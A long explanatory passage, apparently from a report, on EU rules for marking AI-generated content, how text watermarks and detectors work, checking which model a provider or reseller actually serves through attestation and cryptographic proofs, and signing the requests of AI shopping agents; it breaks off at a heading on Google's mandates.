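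A social network couldn't copy Chrome's latest step. Chrome waited until about 95% of page loads were secure before it interrupted people by default, whereas well under 1% of the lead pictures on news sites have a manifest. A platform that refused unsigned pictures would reject almost every honest one, including those that witnesses take with ordinary phones. Even a mild "Not verified" label would appear on nearly everything, and people would soon stop noticing it.

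Gmail's approach might work for a narrower group, such as large advertisers. A platform could require valid records from them because they have technical staff and need the platform's audience. An advertiser would probably fix its files quickly if the platform rejected its campaign. But the platform would first have to read the records reliably, and the rule wouldn't affect a stranger who uploads one false video.

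Platforms also have less reason than Google to enforce such a rule. Spam makes Gmail worse and costs Google money to process, but an entertaining AI video can keep people on a social network longer. California is supplying the missing incentive by law, as Congress did for telephone calls, although California's Transparency Act doesn't require anyone to reject unmarked files. Judging by the telephone system, such a law can greatly increase the number of signatures without making them accurate, especially if signers keep their certificates after making false statements.

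## How AI companies mark what their models produce

The European Union is also using law to supply the missing incentive, but it starts with the companies that make AI generators. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires them to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. It covers pictures, sound, video and text, though text loses any attached record when somebody pastes it into a message.

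### Who has to mark what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires "providers" to mark AI output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers are the companies, public bodies or people who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU under their own name. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. The output must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art.

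Some output is exempt, including source code, very short strings of letters or numbers, and data that passes only between machines. Tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are also exempt. Providers had little time to study the limits of these exemptions, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July, 13 days before the rule began to apply.

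A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, which presumably includes ChatGPT and Gemini, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines.

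The rule also protects a company that marks its output from losing customers to one that doesn't. If only one chatbot watermarked its text, customers who wanted to hide their use of AI could switch to a competitor. Because the rule applies to competitors too, it makes that harder, at least among companies that obey it.

### Two layers of marking

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published the final version on 10 June. They start from the view that no single technique now meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content. Signatories therefore apply two layers:

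- Signed and time-stamped metadata records that AI generated or manipulated the content.
- An imperceptible watermark in the content itself remains if the metadata disappears.

The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the description of the first layer. That gives a large group of companies a legal reason to attach C2PA manifests, which C2PA's members had failed to achieve by persuasion. A provider may use a different technique, or only one technique, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

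A PDF or Word file can hold metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. This requirement applies to plain text of at least 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters considered watermarks too unreliable in shorter text, though they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

Much of the information an investigator would want is optional. The Code encourages but doesn't require providers to record the company, the system and the time of generation. Recording the exact model is also optional. Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output to help them recognise it later, but these can't replace the two layers.

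Signatories also promise to make their best efforts to keep metadata marks on files that users feed into their systems, and not to offer tools meant to circumvent marks. The Code only encourages social networks and search engines to preserve metadata, whereas California will require them to.

The Code is weakest on testing. It calls for low error rates without setting a maximum, and providers test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. C2PA's conformance programme has a similar weakness, though with the Code the authorities can ask for the documents and access to the tools.

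By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for "deployers" (businesses and others that use AI professionally), so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. Midjourney and ElevenLabs, which make popular image and voice generators, are not on the list. Adobe and Amazon are not on it either, although both sit on C2PA's steering committee.

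Companies can legally decline to sign the EU's code on marking AI output. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that they can show compliance in other ways, but may have to compare their measures with the Code's and answer more questions from the authorities. Signing is probably less work for a large company that already marks its output.

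### The icon for people

Viewers need software to read a machine-readable mark. The Act therefore separately requires deployers to tell people about deepfakes and about some AI text on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August, with no grace period, and deployers can't meet it by relying on the provider's hidden mark.

The Code offers three free icons: "AI + GENERATED", "AI + MODIFIED", and a basic "AI" icon that leaves room for further explanation. In user tests in several EU countries, versions with a word such as "modified" did better than versions without one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says the final Code dropped an earlier draft's formal classification of AI-assisted and fully AI-generated content. Deployers can use the basic icon for everything, or their own design if it meets the same conditions.

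The Code requires the icon on a deepfake to be recognisable at first sight, without a click. Meta put its notice for AI-edited pictures inside a menu, which wouldn't meet that standard. Bontcheva and colleagues say the disclosure concerns a picture's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But viewers in the German experiment treated the label "AI-generated" much like "Misleading".

Someone who makes a deepfake privately and posts it for fun isn't a deployer, so they don't have to label it. Text doesn't need a label either if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a notice after proper editing, though the chatbot's provider still had to watermark the draft.

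### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, "cold" and "wet" might be about equally likely after "The weather was".

One well-known kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, usually called green and red. It makes a new division at every step and slightly raises the chance of a green token. If "wet" is green, for example, the model becomes a little more likely to write it. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but a detector with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green tokens.

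In text written without the watermark, about half the tokens will be green by chance. In a passage of *n* tokens, the count averages *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 60%. The average count is then 0.1*n* higher, which is 0.2√*n* standard deviations. The evidence therefore grows with the length of the text, but only with its square root:

| Length in tokens | Average green tokens without the watermark | Average with it | Chance that unwatermarked text reaches the watermarked average |
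|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | About 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

These numbers are illustrative, since real watermarks differ in strength and design, but they show why the Code has a lower limit. At 200 tokens, a detector that flagged passages with 120 or more green tokens would miss nearly half of the watermarked passages and wrongly flag about 30 out of 10,000 human-written ones. These error rates may be acceptable to a researcher estimating how much of a website is AI-written, but they are a poor basis for accusing a student.

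Rewriting weakens the signal because it replaces tokens the model generated. If an edit halves the excess of green tokens, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same confidence level. A full paraphrase or a translation may leave too little signal to detect in a text of any practical length. The Code lists both among the changes that marks should withstand, as far as technically feasible.

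Some text has little room for a watermark. If a user asks a model for the capital of France, one answer is far more likely than any other, and making a different answer more likely in order to mark the text could make the response wrong. Quotations, lists of facts and computer code have the same problem, which is probably one reason the exemption for source code is sensible.

### Does the watermark make writing worse?

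Some users fear that watermarking text by making a model prefer certain words will make its writing worse. The dispute grew in August, when Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing.

The fear has some mathematical basis, because a strong preference for green words would sometimes make the model pick one over a better red word. A weak preference mostly affects choices between words that are about equally good, but the detector then needs more text. Other designs avoid this trade-off on average by using the key instead of a random draw to pick each word. Across many keys, each word keeps the probability the model gave it.

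In 2024 Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini answers, some with its text watermark and some without, and found no significant difference. This supports the experts' view for everyday answers. It doesn't rule out a small loss of quality in a poem or a slogan, where one word matters a lot, but a slogan is well below 200 tokens, so the Code doesn't require it to have a watermark.

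### Google and OpenAI

Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for pictures, sound, video and text. Google also attaches C2PA manifests to its pictures, so it had both layers before the Code existed. Among Google's competitors, Apple has promised to support SynthID, and OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would use SynthID alongside Content Credentials. According to OpenAI's post *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added SynthID to supported audio in July and extended its marking to text in the EU in October.

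With a shared watermark, OpenAI does not have to invent its own. Google gains influence over the technique that others depend on, much as Adobe did with the early C2PA tools.

For text, OpenAI uses a watermark called textGrain. Its help page describes a pattern in the model's word choices, with no hidden characters or unusual punctuation, that a detector can look for even after some edits (OpenAI). Stripping out invisible characters, a trick shared by people who want to disguise AI text, would therefore not affect it.

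OpenAI also runs a public page for checking pictures, audio files and PDFs, and developers can build the same check into their own products. The page shows whether it finds C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark, but it only reports signals that OpenAI associates with its own tools. People may therefore be unable to check for two companies' watermarks in one place, even when both companies use the same watermark technology.

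The page looks for signs that OpenAI's tools "processed" a file, a word that covers editing as well as generation. Someone who uploads a genuine photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a brighter sky may get back a picture with OpenAI's marks. A reader who takes the result to mean that AI invented the scene would make the same mistake that viewers made with Meta's old "Made with AI" label.

### Anthropic and Meta

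Anthropic signed the Code as a provider of both models and systems. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* said that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August would mark their output from the first day. Text would carry a watermark, and files would get signed metadata where Claude supports it. Anthropic was still working on marking for models launched earlier, which had until 2 December to comply.

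Anthropic will apply its marks worldwide and in all its products, including the programming interface that other companies build on. OpenAI announced its text marking specifically for the EU. Anthropic's approach looks more useful to readers, because text crosses borders easily and a European reader can't tell where it was generated. But customers with no connection to Europe will also get the watermark, whether or not they want it.

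Meta seems to have further to go. As far as outsiders could tell in the spring, its image generator relied on an unsigned IPTC metadata field instead of Content Credentials. Meta said in 2024 that it also put an invisible watermark in its AI pictures, which would supply the Code's second layer. But the Code asks for the first layer, the metadata, to be digitally signed. Meta has signed the Code, so it must add a signature or prove that its own method is as good.

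### Detectors for the public

Anyone can read a C2PA manifest with free software, but finding a watermark requires the right detector, so signatories have to offer one free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but it may not charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups.

The Code also tries to protect people who check files. A provider must delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it and may not use it for unrelated purposes, which addresses some of McCollum's worries about websites that check files. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result that includes a hash of the file and the time. A journalist could keep this as proof of what the detector reported, in case the company later changes its tool.

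Text is again an exception, because text detectors make more mistakes and providers may therefore restrict them to verified experts for now. Schools and universities can qualify, but a student may not be able to run the same test on her own essay. She would be wise to ask for the signed result and the detector's error rate for text of that length.

Indicator tested these tools in August 2026. It found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies, and it fooled five of the six. The seven companies without a detector weren't necessarily breaking the law, since systems already on the market had until December to comply. The five detectors that failed are more worrying, because companies had already released them for use. Repeating the test after the deadline would show whether it made a difference.

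No watermark survives every alteration. Cropping, compression, screenshots and re-recording all weaken the signal to some degree, and a skilled person trying to remove it can weaken it further. The Code requires providers to test their watermarks against both ordinary use and deliberate attack. The main alternative is software that recognises unmarked AI content from its general characteristics. The Code makes this optional because its drafters considered it too immature to meet the Act's standard.

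### Too many detectors

A fact-checker with a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which company's generator made it, so, as IPTC points out, she currently has to upload it to each company's system in turn. This takes time and produces false alarms. If each of 50 detectors wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a given genuine picture about 39% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is still about 5%.

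Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way to send a query to the right detector, run a joint detector that other companies may join, or embed a "signpost", a mark that anyone can read and that names the detector to use. They can also choose any other solution that works about as well.

A signpost would largely solve the false alarm problem, because the fact-checker would run one detector instead of 50. The second draft of the Code would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for pictures, audio and video, but Freshfields notes that the final version made it one of the options. The drafters may have changed this for security, since a mark that everyone can read is easier to imitate than a secret one. But if Google chose a joint detector and OpenAI chose signposts, both could comply and a fact-checker might still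 need two procedures.

### Models that people run themselves

A company that runs its model on its own servers can mark every answer before sending it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on a computer they control. The developer can include a marking program, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Some watermarks are part of the model itself and harder to remove, but further training by users may weaken them.

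In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) named open-weight models as one of four areas where the Code needed strengthening. The final version instead softened the requirements for model-level marking. It encourages developers to build watermarks into models but doesn't require them to. For open-source releases, a signatory can meet its duty to discourage people from removing metadata marks just by mentioning the issue in the documentation.

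A stricter Code would have closed only part of this gap. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish open-weight models, have signed the Code and could build watermarks into their models. But copies of older models without watermarks are already on many people's computers, and no new rule can recall them. A business that builds a public image service on such a model becomes a provider and has to mark the output itself, so the marking rule still covers the services that most people use. It has much less effect on someone who runs a model at home. California has chosen instead to regulate the websites that offer models for download.

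Commercial tools have also been slow to mark their output. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), which tested popular image generators before the rule applied, found adequate machine-readable marking in only a minority. Many of the generators were small services built on someone else's model. If the large developers now add marks that these services inherit, the number of tools producing unmarked images could fall quickly with little work from the smaller companies.

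### A found mark and a missing one

A reliable detector that finds a mark provides strong evidence that an AI tool was involved, but one that finds nothing provides hardly any evidence that a human made the content. OpenAI tells developers this. A "not_detected" result can mean that somebody stripped the metadata, that the watermark degraded, or that the file came from an older OpenAI model or another company's model.

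Suppose that 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that 45% of those still carry a mark a detector can find. Suppose also that the detector wrongly flags one genuine picture in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, a picture with a detected mark has about a 99% chance of being AI-generated. If the detector finds no mark, the chance falls only from 20% to about 12%.

A missing mark is even less reassuring when somebody wants to deceive. A person faking a photograph of an explosion can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, so the 45% won't apply to the fakes that matter most. For those, a missing mark may barely change the odds that the picture is fake. Marks are more useful against casual confusion, such as when a harmless AI picture spreads far beyond the people who knew it was a joke.

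Even when a mark is found, it is limited evidence of where the content came from. Someone might discredit a genuine picture by copying a watermark onto it or by making a trivial edit with AI. The mark also usually points to a company and doesn't prove which exact model produced the content.

### Microsoft's case for linking the layers

Young and colleagues at Microsoft argue for combining signed metadata, called a manifest, with a watermark. The manifest is detailed but easy to remove. The watermark stays on the file, and although it carries little information, they want it to lead to a stored copy of the manifest. Because an attacker may be able to manipulate what the watermark detector reports, they would show the public a result only if the hash in the stored copy matches the file.

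The European Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark, but it doesn't require the watermark to link to the manifest. A provider can therefore comply by signing its metadata and adding an unrelated watermark. If a social network then removes the metadata, the provider's detector may be able to report only that a watermark is present. By Microsoft's standard this isn't a high-confidence result, yet the Code requires providers to make such results available to the general public for pictures and sound.

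Microsoft's standard is probably too strict for everyday use. Nearly every picture on a social network has been resized, so its hash won't match and the public would almost never see a result. A well-tested watermark detector is good enough for a joke picture of a politician. The stricter standard makes sense for evidence in court or a picture that could move a stock market, and storing the manifests it needs would cost providers relatively little. They would also have to run the store for years, and most of the people who benefit would not be their customers.

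### The first days after 2 December

The grace period ended on the same day that the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Breaking that ban carries larger fines. In Hungary, Gábor (2026) published *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* ("The new EU rules have taken effect, and trickery with AI is over"), which asked whether students and businesses that use AI should be afraid.

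The legal duty to mark AI output applies to the provider of the chatbot, not to a student who hands in an essay written with it. The risk for students is that a school with access to a text detector will trust it too much. A business counts as a provider, and so has the marking duty, if it offers an AI generator under its own name, even when another company built the model.

No authority appears to have announced a fine for missing marks in the first three days. This is unsurprising, because regulators first need to establish whether a system was on the EU market before August, whether an exemption applies, and whether its marks work as well as the state of the art allows. They can easily prove that a picture lacks a signature, but proving that a text watermark is too weak will be much harder, because the provider holds the key and, for now, chooses the benchmark.

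## Proving which model and software produced an answer

A watermark can show that a particular company's AI helped to write a text, but it usually doesn't identify the exact model. A hospital that has tested a model on medical questions needs to know that the same model, unaltered, is answering its doctors. A court might need the same assurance about a single answer. Most businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their software send questions to somebody else's servers, and they see only the bill and the text that comes back.

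### Resellers and the models they advertise

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The provider could use a smaller model from the same family, or a "quantised" copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. It might also reroute questions to a cheaper model when its servers are busy, without meaning to cheat anyone.

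Most of the published evidence concerns resellers, not the companies that develop the models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, then tested eight models at each of three popular services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a test that compares them with the advertised model's known response patterns. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who used one of these services could publish a finding about Gemini that actually describes another model.

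In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise models by their answers. It recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For resellers that offered GPT-5, the recognition rate ranged from 13% to 97%, so some matched OpenAI's own service on this test.

A reseller's low price is a weak warning sign. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and compared their answers with official ones. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a gap this large could be chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost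 a flag, so a customer can't test a reseller once and rely on the result.

Wu and colleagues do not accuse anyone of swapping models, because a reseller can also change the answers by adding hidden instructions or reusing old replies. Five of the services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The extra tokens might be hidden instructions, or the services might have counted tokens differently.

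### Why test questions can't settle the matter

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. When Cai and colleagues gave three models other than Llama a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, they did so most of the time. Software that recognises writing style works well on unrelated models, but it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when Cai and colleagues used it to tell a model from its own quantised copy. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. On one, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

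Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might affect a model's safety as well as its exam score. A customer may not mind a model scoring 0.4 points lower on an exam of general knowledge, but that exam wouldn't reveal a change in safety.

A provider that swaps models only some of the time is much harder to catch. Suppose the advertised model answers 95% of an auditor's questions correctly and the substitute answers 60%. If the provider uses the substitute for one question in ten, the expected score falls only to 91.5%, and the auditor needs roughly 150 questions before that drop equals two standard errors. If the provider uses it for one question in a hundred, the auditor needs roughly 15,000. *API-TAIL* (October 2026), a paper on detecting such swaps, calls occasional substitution the hard and economically relevant case because it assumes a provider that wants to save money while leaving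 most answers untouched.

The provider may also recognise the test. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a provider that sends likely audit questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. An honest provider can fail the test because its settings differ from the auditor's. For example, it may use a higher "temperature", which makes the model's choice of words more random.

Wu and colleagues mention a simpler remedy that could help customers of resellers, which is for the developer to sign its answers. If OpenAI signed each answer together with the model's name and a hash of the question, a reseller that used another model couldn't produce the signature. However, a reseller that reformatted the answer for good reasons would also invalidate the signature. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants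 to detect. This is true if the customer suspects OpenAI, but not if they suspect the reseller.

### How a chip attests to the software it runs

A customer who doubts the provider itself needs evidence from somebody else, and hardware attestation makes the chip's manufacturer that somebody. Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that isolates code and data even from the people who run the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) and *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describe the main steps, which go roughly as follows:

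1. As the server starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads into the protected area. These hashes are the "measurement".
2. The software creates a pair of keys inside the protected area, and the private key never leaves it.
3. The client, meaning the customer's device or program, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement and the new public key. The random number stops the server from reusing an old report.
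4. The client checks that the chip's signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer, and that the measurement is on a published list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its question with the public key, so that only the software it has just checked can read it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which also develops the company's reference photographs, works this way. According to Apple's security guide, excerpted by ConductAtlas, a security chip in each server verifies the software at start-up and attests to it. Apple lists every approved release in a public log, and others can detect if it removes an entry. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. Outside researchers can inspect the logged software, and the phone's owner doesn't have to do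 anything.

Attestation slows a server fairly little. Cai and colleagues served a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI servers, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of just under 3%. The loss was about 15% with a single request, but a commercial server rarely handles only one at a time.

### What the attestation leaves out

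*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed but doesn't guarantee what the machine computes afterwards. Someone who wants to show an answer to a court also needs a signed statement linking the answer to its question and to the software. A few services offer something like this. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* describes a signed receipt and a hash for each response, which the customer can check against the attestation report.

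The measurement also has to cover the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Otherwise approved software could load the wrong model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the hash of its weights. With a closed model, a customer has to trust the company's claim that a particular hash belongs to the advertised model. The customer could still use the hash to check whether the company had changed the model since an outside auditor tested it.

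Some services don't go this far. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, whose author wrote a program that connects customers to the AI service Venice, reports an audit of Venice's encrypted option. The attestation didn't cover the model weights or the software that serves them. A gateway in front of the model assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program that outsiders could check, and the attestation didn't show whether an operator had given itself remote access. The author still thought the attestation was much better evidence of privacy than a promise not to keep logs, but it provides hardly any evidence of which model answered.

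Even a complete attestation doesn't make an answer true, because a certified model makes the same mistakes as an uncertified one. Just as a signing camera will sign a photo of a fake image on a screen, an attestation will correctly show that a model summarised a forged contract. A user could also instruct a model to reply with a particular sentence and then publish only the reply. An attestation covering the entire prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider, would reveal this to anyone who read the prompt.

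The manufacturer's key is another weak point. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge attestations from Intel's and AMD's latest protected environments. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design against physical attacks, according to OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD*, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix.

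The manufacturers' answer is reasonable for a customer who fears a remote hacker, but much less reassuring for one who suspects the provider, because the provider usually houses the servers itself or can choose who does.

### Who offers attestation, and who checks it

The largest sellers of AI models don't yet let API customers confirm through hardware attestation which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that none offered this or supplied a certificate for each answer. Amazon and Google do rent out protected machines, so Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, but only so that their own systems can detect changes when a customer sends the reasoning back.

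Where companies have adopted attestation, they mostly use it to sell privacy. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes protected servers that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp and Google uses for its Private AI Compute service. *OpenPcc* (2026) says Google's assurances are difficult to verify. In September the Canadian company Cohere added this protection to Model Vault, which gives each business customer its own servers. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). A bank may choose a provider because nobody else can read its prompts. Proof of the model's identity wins fewer customers, presumably because most already assume they are getting the model they pay for.

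Smaller providers that advertise attestation don't always pass an independent check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a dashboard run by Andrew Miller, tests their evidence daily. In a version from May 2026, only one of 22 listed models passed every automated check. Some of the others had timed out or were no longer available, so the result is better evidence of unreliability than of cheating. But the dashboard also reports a real substitution on 5 May. A customer's program requested a DeepSeek model and, by comparing that name with the one in the evidence, found that a Qwen model would answer.

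The dashboard discloses that it relies on a checking program from Phala that reads statements from Nvidia and Intel without verifying their signatures. Similarly, C2PA's free software left revocation checks off by default. *Private inference*, from the provider Chutes, warns customers not to treat evidence in the right format as proof unless the cryptographic check has run.

Nobody appears to have published how many customers check attestations. Apple's devices check them automatically, but a Venice customer needs a separate program or an app with the check built in. Venice's encrypted option also handles "tool calls" badly. AI agents depend on these requests by a model to use another program, so people who run agents have a reason to give up the protection.

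Providers currently supply several kinds of evidence, so a common format would make checking easier. In August OPAQUE (2026), which sells protected AI computing, announced TRACE, an open standard, with AMD, Intel and others. C2PA's experience suggests that a shared format won't be enough unless the programs that read it also check the same things.

### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then supplies, along with an answer, a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the question asked. Anyone can check the proof, and a "zero-knowledge" version keeps the weights secret, which suits companies that sell closed models.

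Producing these proofs still takes much longer than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. A proof for 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the same step without a proof. Song estimates that the most efficient full system takes about 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to process a prompt. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, but some of the improvement came from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights.

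Song's more basic objection is that most full proofs cover a simplified copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while real servers use faster arithmetic with small rounding errors. The two can produce different text in a long answer, and an honest provider then can't prove that its model produced the answer it gave.

Checking a sample of the computation takes less work than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the provider commits to a record of its calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. If a tenth of the record is wrong and the checker examines 30 independent parts, the chance of finding an error is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because the sample could easily miss a small change.

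Song applies sampling to the arithmetic that servers actually use. By default the system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. That should still catch a provider that swapped the whole model, because nearly all of its computation would be wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Producing one proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, but an ordinary computer can check a proof of that size in about a hundredth of a second.

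Ansari expects hardware attestation for AI services to need two to three more years and proofs to need five to ten. The estimate for proofs may be too cautious, given how far costs have fallen since zkLLM appeared in 2024. Proofs could also become useful before they are cheap enough for every chat. If a proof costs 80 times as much as a one-cent answer, a company won't buy one for each customer question, but 80 cents is negligible in a lawsuit over a single answer. To make a proof later, the provider would have to commit to its model in advance and keep the necessary records.

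## Signing what AI agents do

Proof of which model is running tells a shop little about an AI agent that arrives to buy something. An agent acts on somebody's behalf, so a shop or bank may want to know four separate things:

- Is this an agent or a person?
- Whose agent is it?
- What did its user allow it to do?
- What did it actually do?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120. The agent reads pages at several shops, picks a pair and pays. Three public signing schemes cover different parts of this task. Web Bot Auth signs the agent's requests to websites, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs its approach to the shop, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) signs the permission to pay.

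### The agent's requests to the shop

Programs that visit websites have long identified themselves with a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program, but anyone can copy one. Websites can also check the internet address a request comes from, but many agents run on rented cloud servers, so websites can learn little from the address about who runs them.

With Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its requests. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The company behind the agent publishes its public keys at a web address. When the agent asks the shop for a page, it sends a signature and that address, and the shop fetches the keys and checks the signature. A company that delivers and protects websites, such as Cloudflare, can do this for the shop. The shop can then recognise the agent on later visits, limit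 how many pages it requests, or block it. The shop and the company behind the agent need no earlier agreement, much as a mail service can check an email signature from a domain it has never dealt with.

A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request, not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can drop one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents.

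The signature may also cover less than a shop expects. At a minimum, it covers the shop's domain name, the address of the keys and the period when it is valid, but not the page or the order. Until it expires, anyone with a copy of a minimal signature could reuse it for a different request to the same shop, so the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can choose to sign more, including a hash of the data it sends. For our customer, that hash would connect the signature to one pair of shoes at $115. The draft leaves the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A shop may also check one signature and then let the agent continue in a session, so later steps may be unsigned.

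The draft forbids agents and websites from signing with a shared secret key, which would help in a dispute because either of them could have made a signature with that key. But the draft has no revocation mechanism. If a thief copies a key, the company can only remove it from the published list, and websites that saved the old list will accept the key until they refresh it. In the draft's example, a saved list lasts one day, far less than the months for which a forged Nikon picture kept passing one validator.

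Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major say that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. A shop still has to guess from an unsigned visitor's behaviour whether it is dealing with an agent or a person.

### Visa's list of approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature. The agent signs a message to the shop, and the shop or its content delivery network checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat. The message indicates whether the agent is requesting more details about a specific product or trying to buy it, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*.

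The registry helps a shop that has never heard of the company behind the agent, since Visa has at least approved the agent. Visa also says the signature lets a merchant verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. That slightly overstates what the signature proves, because the key belongs to the agent, not the customer. The shop gets an approved agent's statement that the customer wants the shoes. This is probably enough for a pair of shoes, provided Visa removes agents that make false statements. American telephone companies work under a similar arrangement, and their oversight body has rarely withdrawn signing rights for false attestations.

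Visa's Birwadker told VentureBeat that merchants would need no new code, though some may have to connect to Visa's developer service to check signatures. At launch, the specifications applied only to Visa's network. Visa said it was working with standards bodies and would make its protocol compatible with others, including one for cryptocurrency payments.

### Google's signed mandates

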